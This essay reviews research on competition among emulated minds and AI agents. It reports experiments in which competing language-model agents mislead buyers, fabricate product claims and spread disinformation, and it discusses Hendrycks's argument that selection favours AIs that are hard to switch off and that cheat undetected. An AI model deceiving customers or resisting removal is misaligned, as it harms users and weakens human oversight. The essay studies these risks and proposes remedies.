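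Carlsmith compares a world of unrestrained competition to nature today, which some people love and others find appalling. He regrets the name "locusts" because it invites readers to condemn these agents before considering what their lives would be like. But he would not simply let the competition run, because he finds it plausible that the result would be very bad.

His doubts about consciousness matter less for the early em economy, since ems copied from humans would presumably be conscious if any software could be. But consciousness alone would not make their economy humane, because the minds in Bostrom's all-work scenario are conscious too.

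### The dangers of holding competition back

The obvious remedy is to stop power-seeking agents from arising or growing strong. A government might forbid people to create them, or limit reproduction, economic growth, new technology, weapons and the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this restraint, but he finds it frightening. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him.

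Restraining competition might not be possible. The authorities would have to foresee which kinds of mind would become dangerous and prevent competition from continuing inside their own institutions. They would also have to keep their own values from drifting, without stopping people from learning and changing their minds. Assadi likewise warns that attempts to stop competition from eroding values may fail or increase other risks. A restrained civilisation would also probably lose if it met an unrestrained one from another star, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for us to have such neighbours.

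Restraint could also go wrong. People who argue for central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and Carlsmith warns that they may get something much worse. Carlsmith lists tyranny, which Bostrom also feared from a singleton, along with stagnation, incompetence, cultural uniformity and the vices of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out. He wants people to weigh these dangers against those of competition in each case. When an audience member remarked that his conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do to capitalism, he more or less agreed that it came down to finding the right mix of freedom and control.

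In the example of the two lineages, a fairly mild rule would be enough. If every lineage had to spend a tenth of its return on something other than growth, both would grow at 4.5 per cent and the music lovers would keep their half. But a lineage that secretly broke the rule for 200 periods would end up 2.6 times richer than one that obeyed it, so enforcement would have to reach everyone and last as long as the competition did. Lineages that wanted more leisure themselves would have reason to help. Those that cared only about growth would look for ways to cheat, and the more of them there were, the more surveillance the rule would need. A rule adopted while most ems still wanted free evenings would therefore restrict liberty less than one adopted after selection had made such ems rare.

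## Experiments with language-model agents under competition

Researchers cannot test on real ems how quickly competition would weaken a taste for free evenings, but they can put language models into small artificial markets and see how their behaviour changes. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of human writing how to continue text. An *agent* is a language model working on a task, usually under a *system prompt*, which is standing instructions that it reads before each job. Its habits come partly from humans, its owner can run any number of identical copies, and people can keep the agents that earn most and drop the rest.

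### How humanlike the agents are

Early models often behaved much like people in economists' games. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reviews several such results. One model almost always accepted offers of half or more of a sum of money and refused offers of a tenth or less, as human subjects do. GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and GPT-4 acted charitably when it was ahead and enviously when it was behind.

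Newer models look less kind in such tests. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which each player gains by being selfish. Five nearly always chose the selfish option, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the result may reflect obedience as much as selfishness.

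Agents also differ from ems in ways that limit the comparison. An em would reproduce the causes of one person's behaviour, whereas a language model learns to match the writing of millions of people, and its maker then trains it further in how to behave. Most agents in these experiments have no memory of earlier jobs. A few words can also change an agent's behaviour far more than they would change most people's. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in a game about paying into a common fund. Its strategies cooperated 67 per cent of the time when the request used words such as "altruistic", and 9 per cent when it used words such as "selfish".

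Competition can change what agents do in the same three ways as in the card-player example. An agent may respond to an incentive while the underlying model stays the same. Its owner may train the model to win, which is a form of value drift if the model has values. Or owners may copy the agents that win and drop the rest, which is selection.

### Training a model to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social-media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini from short character sketches, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method,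 they also trained it to predict the simulated people's reasons. They trained each model for one pass over 1,024 examples per task and tested it on 1,024 new ones.

Trained models won 50 to 58 per cent of their contests against the original models, depending on the model, task and method. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training by the second method.

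| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

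Nine of the ten rates rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product listing did not mention the material. Still, GPT-4o found no misrepresentation in about 97 per cent of the trained Llama's pitches, and Qwen's increase in misrepresentation was about four pitches in 1,024. The clearest deterioration was in Qwen's posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts became more accurate and won more attention. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

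It is also unclear how much of the dishonesty came from learning to win. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on losing or randomly chosen messages, so training of any kind might have caused part of the change. They repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education and income instead of character. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but electoral disinformation stayed level on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

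El and Zou compared simulated customers with real people in one case. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, about the same as in the simulation. A safeguard in OpenAI's commercial service blocked the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on it. They report no similar barrier to training models for sales or attention.

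Ems could face similar pressure if employers kept retraining them on whatever pitch had won the last contract. Rewarding pitches without checking whether they were true could make ems dishonest, even if no employer wanted that.

### Sellers told only to be chosen

Competition can make agents less honest even if nobody retrains them. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built one market from ten real programs that collect data from Amazon and another from ten that collect data from Instagram. They ran each program beforehand to see which of 360 questions it could answer. The best Amazon program answered 92 per cent, and four answered none.

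In each round, a seller agent could rewrite its program's description, and buyer agents read the descriptions to choose a program for each question. The sellers' only instruction was to aim to be selected more often in the next round. Each seller could see a real sample of its own program's output, its rivals' descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each program.

Sellers running on all five commercial models tested began to advertise kinds of data that their programs usually failed to return. With four of the models, the final descriptions contained, on average, less than one claim that the seller's own sample contradicted, and buyers got as many answers as before. Sellers running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 such claims per Amazon description, out of a possible twelve, and copied the wording of popular rivals. Once the descriptions were nearly alike, buyers began choosing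 programs by their place in the list. Buyers had been getting answers to 89 per cent of their Amazon questions, but this fell to about 30 per cent, compared with the 28 per cent they would have got by choosing at random.

Nobody trained the sellers or removed the unsuccessful ones, and they started each round without memory, so they were responding to an incentive. Since the incentive was the same for all five models, the difference between them must come from the models and the software around them. Whatever four of the models had learned about honesty was enough to protect buyers, at least in this market. The market was also a hard test by Millidge's standards, because programs appeared under random code names and a seller could not lose its reputation by cheating.

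The threat of losing a reputation makes some agents more honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests six ways of asking competing merchant agents to tell the truth. Under pressure to win, the merchants had fabrication rates of 82 to 99 per cent without such a request and 43 to 93 per cent with one. Only an explicit warning about a reputation penalty helped much, and only with the two more advanced models, whose rates fell to 48 and 43 per cent. Because the prompts pushed the agents to win, the rates are weak evidence of how often the same models would lie in ordinary use.

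Agents can also behave better when competition is less severe. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world whose agents had no instructions about how to treat one another. They attacked each other when they competed to survive, but the attacks stopped completely when every agent survived and they competed only for mates.

### Copying the agents that stay solvent

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of selection by telling agents nothing about the competition or its rules and giving them no feedback or memory. Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did a sum with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer, right or wrong. Agents started with 1,000 units and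 went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for a wrong answer. In a second, they paid nothing for mistakes but one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. A third group, the control, had no money, and in each round Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents at random with reworded copies of others. They ran each version ten times.

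| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell even though no rule rewarded wrong answers. Claude does sums better when it writes out the steps, and selection for short answers removed them. Across all the agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. By the end, some prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

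Something similar could happen to friendship among ems. In the earlier calculation, employers who chose people for one trait also shifted every trait correlated with it. Pilgrim and colleagues show this happening without anyone intending it, though the correlation in their work is much stronger than any shown between friendliness and output.

The market was also harsh. At first, the average agent spent about 309 units to earn 100, which would bankrupt it in the fifth round. At the end, it was still losing about 60 units a round. An em economy would settle nearer the point where pay covers costs, so selection might be slower.

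In the control, which had no selection, rewording alone seems to have made the prompts more elaborate and the answers more accurate, although with only ten runs this could be chance. If this drift is real, selection for cheap answers overcame drift in the opposite direction, and drift supplied some of the improvement in the market with fines. Selection still mattered in that market, because accuracy ended well above the control's.

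This experiment tested arithmetic rather than kindness, and it changed only the prompts. The underlying Claude model stayed the same and could have shown its working again under different instructions. A copied mind shaped by many rounds of selection might have no unaltered self to return to.

### When selection favours cooperation

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes studied whether agents could become more generous over generations. They gave 12 agents 10 units each and paired them at random for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give away any part of its wealth, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors saw what the recipient had recently given to someone else, so generosity could earn a good reputation. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations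 and did five runs with each of three models.

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate in three of their five runs. The first generation's generosity seems to have mattered, since it gave away an average of between 50 and 54 per cent in the successful runs but 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. GPT-4o agents became less cooperative in all five runs. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents rose in several runs, then collapsed. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents pay to reduce another agent's wealth, Claude agents benefited, but Gemini agents punished one another in 14 per cent of their encounters and ended up poorer.

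Selection was only one cause of these changes. The agents knew that only the richest half would survive and could respond to that incentive, and newcomers learned from the survivors. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often meaner. This could reflect a tendency of each model that is unrelated to competition. Vallinder and Hughes had no control group without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues later included one in their own experiment.

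Newer models can still sustain cooperation between pairs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds. In each simulation, 12 agents multiplied according to their winnings until only one kind was left. When the three kinds started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Even when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, they took over less often than the 67 per cent expected by chance.

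This advantage largely disappeared when each move had a 10 per cent chance of coming out wrong, since an accidental betrayal can provoke retaliation. With these errors, aggressive agents that started in the majority took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, roughly as often as they would by chance. Matches of 1,000 rounds also favour cooperation far more than the single deals a short-lived em copy would make.

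Tewolde and colleagues tested how much the rules matter. They used the models' winnings to calculate what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. The table shows what share of the possible gains from cooperation the models achieved, where zero means everyone is selfish.

| Rules of the game | Equal mix of six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no further rules | 7% | 2% |
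| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% | 100% |

Selection therefore removed the little cooperation there was under one set of rules and made cooperation almost universal under three others. A public record of past behaviour worked less well than one would expect from Millidge's argument. Agents that changed partners every round achieved 32 per cent of the possible gains when they saw only their new partner's record, and 23 per cent when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

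Judging by the reasons they gave, the agents cooperated mostly out of self-interest, which is the calculated helpfulness that Millidge's critics distinguish from friendship. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without extra rules, and selection worked against it when those rules were absent. But its cooperation may not have been kindness, since it sometimes chose at random in order to be unpredictable.

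Cooperation is much harder to sustain in large, anonymous groups. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each picked one of three models and asked it for either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. The agents played 20-round games about shared resources. They could not talk, and they saw only how many others had cooperated. After each generation, every user compared results with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's choices if that user had scored higher. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations each for every game and group size.

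In the common-fund game, 40 per cent of users in groups of four were still choosing public-spirited strategies at the end, compared with only 11 per cent in groups of 64. The small groups achieved 65 per cent of the best possible result and the large ones 4 per cent. Large groups also cooperated less in the other two games, which concerned a shared danger and a resource that could run out.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Each contribution of 1 to the common fund is doubled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to contain only cooperators by chance. Such a group does so well that other users copy its members, much as Muir's most productive cages supplied the next generation of hens. Selection acted on the users' choices of model and instruction, and the models did not change.

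Both studies tested GPT-5.4 Mini, with very different results. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, its cooperative strategies took over in 70 per cent of runs under one style of prompt, more than any other model's. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, users who asked it for selfish strategies made up 65 per cent of the population in one game and 80 per cent in another. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the conflict. Because the same model can look cooperative in one study and selfish in the other, neither result is good evidence of what it would value in an economy with different rules.

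## From the em economy to an AI economy: gradual disempowerment and value drift

Because the same language model can cooperate under one set of rules and not under another, experiments with today's agents cannot settle what a competitive AI economy would value. The forecasts about ems offer an indirect argument. An em is the most humanlike artificial mind anyone has proposed, so if its humanity could not keep a competitive economy humane, there is less reason to rely on the humanity of a language model. The argument has five steps:

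1. Ems would start with a complete human psychology.
2. Free copying at subsistence wages would still wear away their humane values.
3. Human psychology is therefore not enough to keep an economy humane.
4. An AI trained on human writing has at most part of that psychology.
5. So humanlike dispositions in AI do not guarantee a humane economy either.

### Testing the steps

The first step is true by definition if the emulation is good enough. But a complete psychology includes ambition and resentment as well as affection, and the people whose brains are scanned might be unusual.

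Hanson and Millidge dispute the second step, which is worded too strongly. Nobody has measured how much friendship or play would reduce an em's output, and farmers kept their taste for leisure through some four hundred generations of scarcity. But the third step needs only a weaker claim, that humane values could plausibly give way if nothing else protected them. The case for that is good. Friendship is useful at work only until somebody finds a cheaper substitute, and small disadvantages compound quickly when employers choose new templates every week.

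The fourth step is roughly right about language models, which learn from what people wrote and never had a childhood or a body. But the fifth step follows only if the missing parts of human psychology would have helped. If they would have done harm, part of human psychology could be enough even though the whole is not. An AI with human patience and courtesy but no envy or tribal loyalty might stay humane more reliably than a human would, which is close to Caplan's reason for feeling safer among robot-like ems. Its developers would have to be able to choose which parts it learned, and choose well.

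Ems and AIs also differ in what they need. An em economy is inhumane if its workers have no time for their friends, but an AI that neither has nor wants friends loses nothing by working all night. People could enjoy what it earns, as in Carlsmith's example of an AI that makes money for its owner's pleasures. An AI economy could therefore be humane even if its workers had no humane values, as long as they kept working for people.

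A modest version of the fifth step still holds. Humanlike dispositions don't guarantee a humane economy, but AI might do better than ems if its makers could keep its values more stable than people's, or if it faced less severe competition.

### Hendrycks on natural selection among AIs

In 2023 Hendrycks argued for a similar conclusion, though his main argument doesn't mention ems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions under which natural selection acts on any population: its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds multiply more than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI agents differ from one another, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers use some much more than others.

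Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose a company has two AI assistants. It can switch one off in a minute, but the other is built into its payroll, email and stock control. When the company needs to save money, it will drop the first. After many such decisions, the assistants still in use will be the ones that are hard to remove, even if nobody designed them that way. He also expects that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law would outperform one told never to break it, because the first has more options.

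His evidence that competition already reduces human control comes from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems, which taught themselves, are far more capable, but their developers understand them less well. This shows that developers will give up some understanding for better performance. It is weak evidence that AIs become selfish, because a system that nobody understands can still follow instructions.

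Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general description of how the average of a trait changes in a population. It also shows where a developer could intervene:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an agent's level of a trait such as honesty, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, *w̄* is the average number of copies, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait from one round to the next. The covariance term measures selection, which lowers average honesty if honest agents leave fewer copies. The last term covers changes between an agent and its successors, including value drift and deliberate retraining.

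Suppose agents that mislead customers leave 10 per cent more copies per round than honest ones. If developers find and correct 5 per cent of the misleading agents each round, those agents still spread until they make up 45 per cent of the population. If developers correct 10 per cent, the misleading agents slowly die out. Fairly modest retraining can therefore outweigh selection, but only if developers can recognise the misleading agents and are willing to correct them even though customers prefer them.

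Stability alone would achieve much less, because a language model that its developer never alters keeps its faults as well as its virtues. Bostrom made the same objection to perfect copying. AI developers have an advantage because they can edit their models and control many of the copies at once. Nobody knows how reliably they could keep correcting models' values over many generations, particularly if AIs did most of the work of designing their successors.

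### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks treats AI too much like a wild animal. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Dog breeders selected for docility, and people choosing AIs can likewise favour obedience and a lack of aggression. So even a ruthless market might not produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which superintelligent AIs go feral and reproduce without human control.

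In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry emphasizes what the selection pressures are and who controls reproduction. He also rejects another common reason for expecting AI to seek power, which is that almost any goal gives an agent a motive to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), his restatement for a general audience, he says this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

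Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeding. People who can formally choose an AI may have little real choice if their rivals will use the most competitive one. A developer who breeds AIs for competitiveness has much the same effect as natural selection, and in his view nearly all industrial AI development already works this way. He adds that anyone who dismisses natural selection has to show either that it will not occur or that it will be weak. To show that it will be weak, they would have to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones, and that they will compete little.

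Domestication is a good answer to the fear that AIs will seize power for themselves, but it does less to keep an economy humane, because breeders select animals for their own purposes. Caplan's slave owner likewise selects ems for obedience, and the resulting economy is safe for him and horrible for them. Obedient AIs could also harm people other than their owners, as a well-trained guard dog can.

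### How people select models in 2026

Developers, customers and governments all influence which AI models do the world's work. A developer refines a newly trained model on answers and tasks that people or programs have graded, then compares several versions and releases the one it prefers. Most of this process changes a single model, much as an employer might retrain the card players instead of replacing them. Selection in the strict sense begins when customers decide which of the released models to run. A trait can also spread without anyone copying the model that has it, because developers imitate what works for their competitors.

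Developers also choose a model's traits for reasons other than efficiency. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes choices about training data and later restrictions as "foundational imprints" that may pass from one model to its successors. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with the country's binding content rules, and Elon Musk and his company xAI have presented their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". Jedlička also contrasts the European Union's stricter laws with the United States' largely voluntary approach, so the same model may face different limits in different places.

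Customers reward reliability when failures are expensive for them. Suppose one model costs 1 per job and fails 5 per cent of the time, while another costs 0.50 and fails 10 per cent of the time. If each failure costs the customer 20, a job costs 2 on average with the first model and 2.50 with the second, so the customer chooses the more reliable one. If three-quarters of the harm falls on someone else, each failure costs the customer only 5. The average costs are then 1.25 and 1, so the customer switches to the less reliable model. A law that makes customers pay for all the harm would reverse the choice, and nobody would have to judge which model has better values.

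This competition differs from an em's competition for subsistence. An em at subsistence that wastes 5 per cent of its day cannot pay its rent. A language model has no rent to pay, so if it uses 5 per cent more computing power to check whether its answers are true, its customers pay slightly more or its developer earns slightly less. Investors may also support an unprofitable model for years. Frontier developers therefore have some slack, which they can use for honesty and safety. But the company decides how to use that slack, and in a close race it may use it to get ahead.

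Conditions are closer to subsistence where many sellers offer nearly identical services for no more than the computing costs, or where users keep copying whatever instructions earn most. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, Claude's careful working disappeared within 25 rounds under that kind of pressure, although the model never changed. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, also divide the control of reproduction that Boudry describes among thousands of breeders. A developer can retrain its next release to correct a bad trait, but it cannot recall the copies that other people already run.

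### Societies that no longer need people

Competition could also harm people without making any AI selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. If AI gradually replaces that participation, much of what keeps these systems serving people disappears. The paper contrasts this with the sudden takeover by a hostile AI that earlier work on AI risk emphasised. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* is a version for ICML, a machine-learning conference.

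The economy needs people as workers, so it pays them, and their spending influences what firms produce. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that educated their citizens and gave them votes got more productive economies and better armies, so treating citizens well was partly a way to compete with other states. Cultures need living people to carry them on, and a culture that ruined its members would usually lose ground to others. Kulveit summarises the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* by saying that civilisation serves people mostly because they are extremely useful to it.

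The three losses could reinforce one another. If people earn less, they have less money to influence politics, and a government that needs them less may then do less to protect their income. AI-generated films, news and conversation could persuade people that the change is harmless. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of influence would become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

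*Gradual Disempowerment* gives Hanson's ems only two sentences, but they are a useful test of its argument. In an economy run by ems, human minds still do the work, buy the goods and write the songs, so the society should stay humane if human participation is enough to keep it that way. But the ems could still work nearly all the time, because each is easy to replace. Being useful to the economy wouldn't necessarily protect them, since slaves were also extremely useful to the economies that mistreated them.

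Workers are protected by the loss their employer would suffer if they left. Suppose a hospital earns 100 a day from an exceptional surgeon and would earn 40 from the next best one. She can demand up to 60 a day more than the other surgeon. If the hospital can start a copy of her within a minute, she can demand nothing extra, even though the hospital still needs her skill just as much. The argument about disempowerment therefore needs refining, because being needed helps people only if they are hard to replace and can refuse to work.

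A biological surgeon in the same city would be worse off than the em in one respect. The em still earns its hardware rent because somebody wants its work. But if ems can do everything she can do for less than the price of her food, no employer has a reason to pay her enough to live on. However kindly the ems treat one another, she needs property, public support or help from someone who cares about her.

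*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world where people might still hold many of the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that human workers may face competition from teams of people and AI before they face it from AI alone. If a newspaper's editor approved whatever the AI drafted, and the paper undersold its rivals, the number of human editors would stay the same, but human judgement would have lost much of its influence on the news.

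### Whether owning capital would protect people

One critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but denies that this would leave them poor or powerless as a group. It argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, copying may drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax any surplus.

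On this view, the same argument that implies ems will be poor also implies that hardware owners will be rich. Suppose AI workers earn 600 of an economy's 1,000 units of income and pay all of it in rent for hardware. If people own the hardware and everything else, they receive the whole 1,000 without working. Even if ownership is very unequal, the rest need not be destitute. If one person in a population of 100 owns 90 per cent of the capital, the other 99 share 100 units, or about 1 each. They would be better off than in an earlier economy that paid them 0.6 each in wages. But people could no longer exert pressure by going on strike, and anyone who owned no capital would have no income.

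The critique therefore predicts that power would become concentrated in a small group, and doubts that everyone would lose it. It questions why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would compete so hard that they disempowered themselves, especially if honest and highly capable AI warned them what was happening. The critique is presented as rough notes, and includes a guess that such an outcome is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AIs with bad aims. The question is still a good one, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing about ordinary citizens than about heads of state.

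A small elite that kept its power would not make the economy humane for everyone else. It might support them generously, out of affection or a wish to be admired, but it would not have to.

The critique also assumes that property rights would last. *Dos Capital*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, collects objections to this. Yudkowsky compares a claim to own a superintelligence to waving an index card at the sea, and Oliver Habryka says that property ownership has not historically survived changes this large. Hanson hoped that ems would respect human property because they would need the same courts to protect their own. An AI that owned nothing would not need that protection, so his reasoning applies poorly to AI. AIs might still respect property because their developers had trained them to.

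### Oil states and early taxes

Governments that rely on oil already get much of their revenue without depending on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as a warning and says that most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for many public jobs and services. They are better evidence that a government can provide for its citizens while giving them little political power.

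Norway is the hopeful example. Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, quotes a best case from the blog No Set Gauge, in which AI wealth makes the world a more unequal and "much richer Norway". Everyone lives well, but people without capital lose any chance of affecting the wider world. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, so its voters could decide how to share the money while the state still depended on their work.

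The same consideration supports the paper's main proposal, a tax on the use of AI that governments would pass before they lost their reason to care about citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* leans toward waiting. It argues that because the process is gradual, people will later understand the problem better and have capable AI to help them. That argument is sensible for the details of a tax but riskier as a reason to postpone all action, because citizens' power to make demands could shrink while they waited.

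*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more precise test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. This could happen while they remained numerous and prosperous. Depending on AI would not be enough by itself, because people may still be able to replace what they depend on, as a patient can choose another surgeon. A practical version of the test is whether a country could still remove the AI systems that run its courts or power stations, and how much its people would suffer if it did.

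### Whether people would resist

Jedlička mainly objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out politics. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and its citizens watch passively as they lose influence. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than their predecessors. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form an opposing bloc, and outcomes to differ between political systems.

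This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes nothing will interrupt the trend. But Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had power because studios still needed scripts from people. Once AI can do the work, a strike costs an employer nothing, and Kulveit and colleagues think that automated security forces could contain a revolt. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early. It might also fail to spread, since countries may fear that slowing down would leave them behind their rivals.

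People also have to notice that they are losing something. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural change is especially hard to resist because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. If AI companions gradually taught people to prefer easy company to difficult friends, most of them might feel no loss and so have no reason to protest. This would be value drift in people rather than in machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who used AI badly would visibly do worse and that others would copy those who flourished. Such copying could help with an addiction that ruins lives within a year or two, but it would work less well against a change that affected nearly everyone over a generation.

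Ems could check for value drift in a way that people can't. A lineage could restart a copy saved fifty years earlier, show it how its members now live, and ask what it thought. If the old copy were horrified, it might only be showing the prejudices of its time, but the others would at least learn that they had changed.

### Two failures and their remedies

Competition could make an em economy inhumane for the ems by removing their leisure and then their wish for it. The economy could also be humane for the ems while biological humans are neglected because nobody needs them. A measure that prevents one of these outcomes may do little to prevent the other.

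| Measure | Ems losing friendship and leisure | Biological humans whom nobody needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in hardware and AI companies | Helps only the ems who own some | Helps for as long as courts enforce ownership |
| A tax on computing, shared out equally | Free copying soon makes each share tiny | Helps if only humans receive it |
| Limits on copying and working hours | Helps if every competitor obeys | Delays the loss of their jobs |
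| Choosing kind people to scan | Slows the loss | Helps while the affection lasts |

Language models raise the second problem more directly than the first, since nobody knows whether they have any experiences or would miss free time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that could argue for their interests at machine speed. A follow-up post, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, warns that these delegates would be at a disadvantage against a corporation. The corporation's AIs could share one plan, while a million citizens' delegates would each have different instructions. To act together, the delegates would need something like a union or a political party, which citizens would have to form.

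The two remedies can also conflict. In an em economy, retired humans who live on hardware rents gain when rents rise, but higher rents leave working ems less time outside work. Giving every human a share of the hardware would protect humans from neglect, but it would also give them a reason to vote against limits on copying. The same conflict would arise with AIs that have experiences, though not with AIs that feel nothing. If it did arise, the people best placed to resolve it would be profiting from it.
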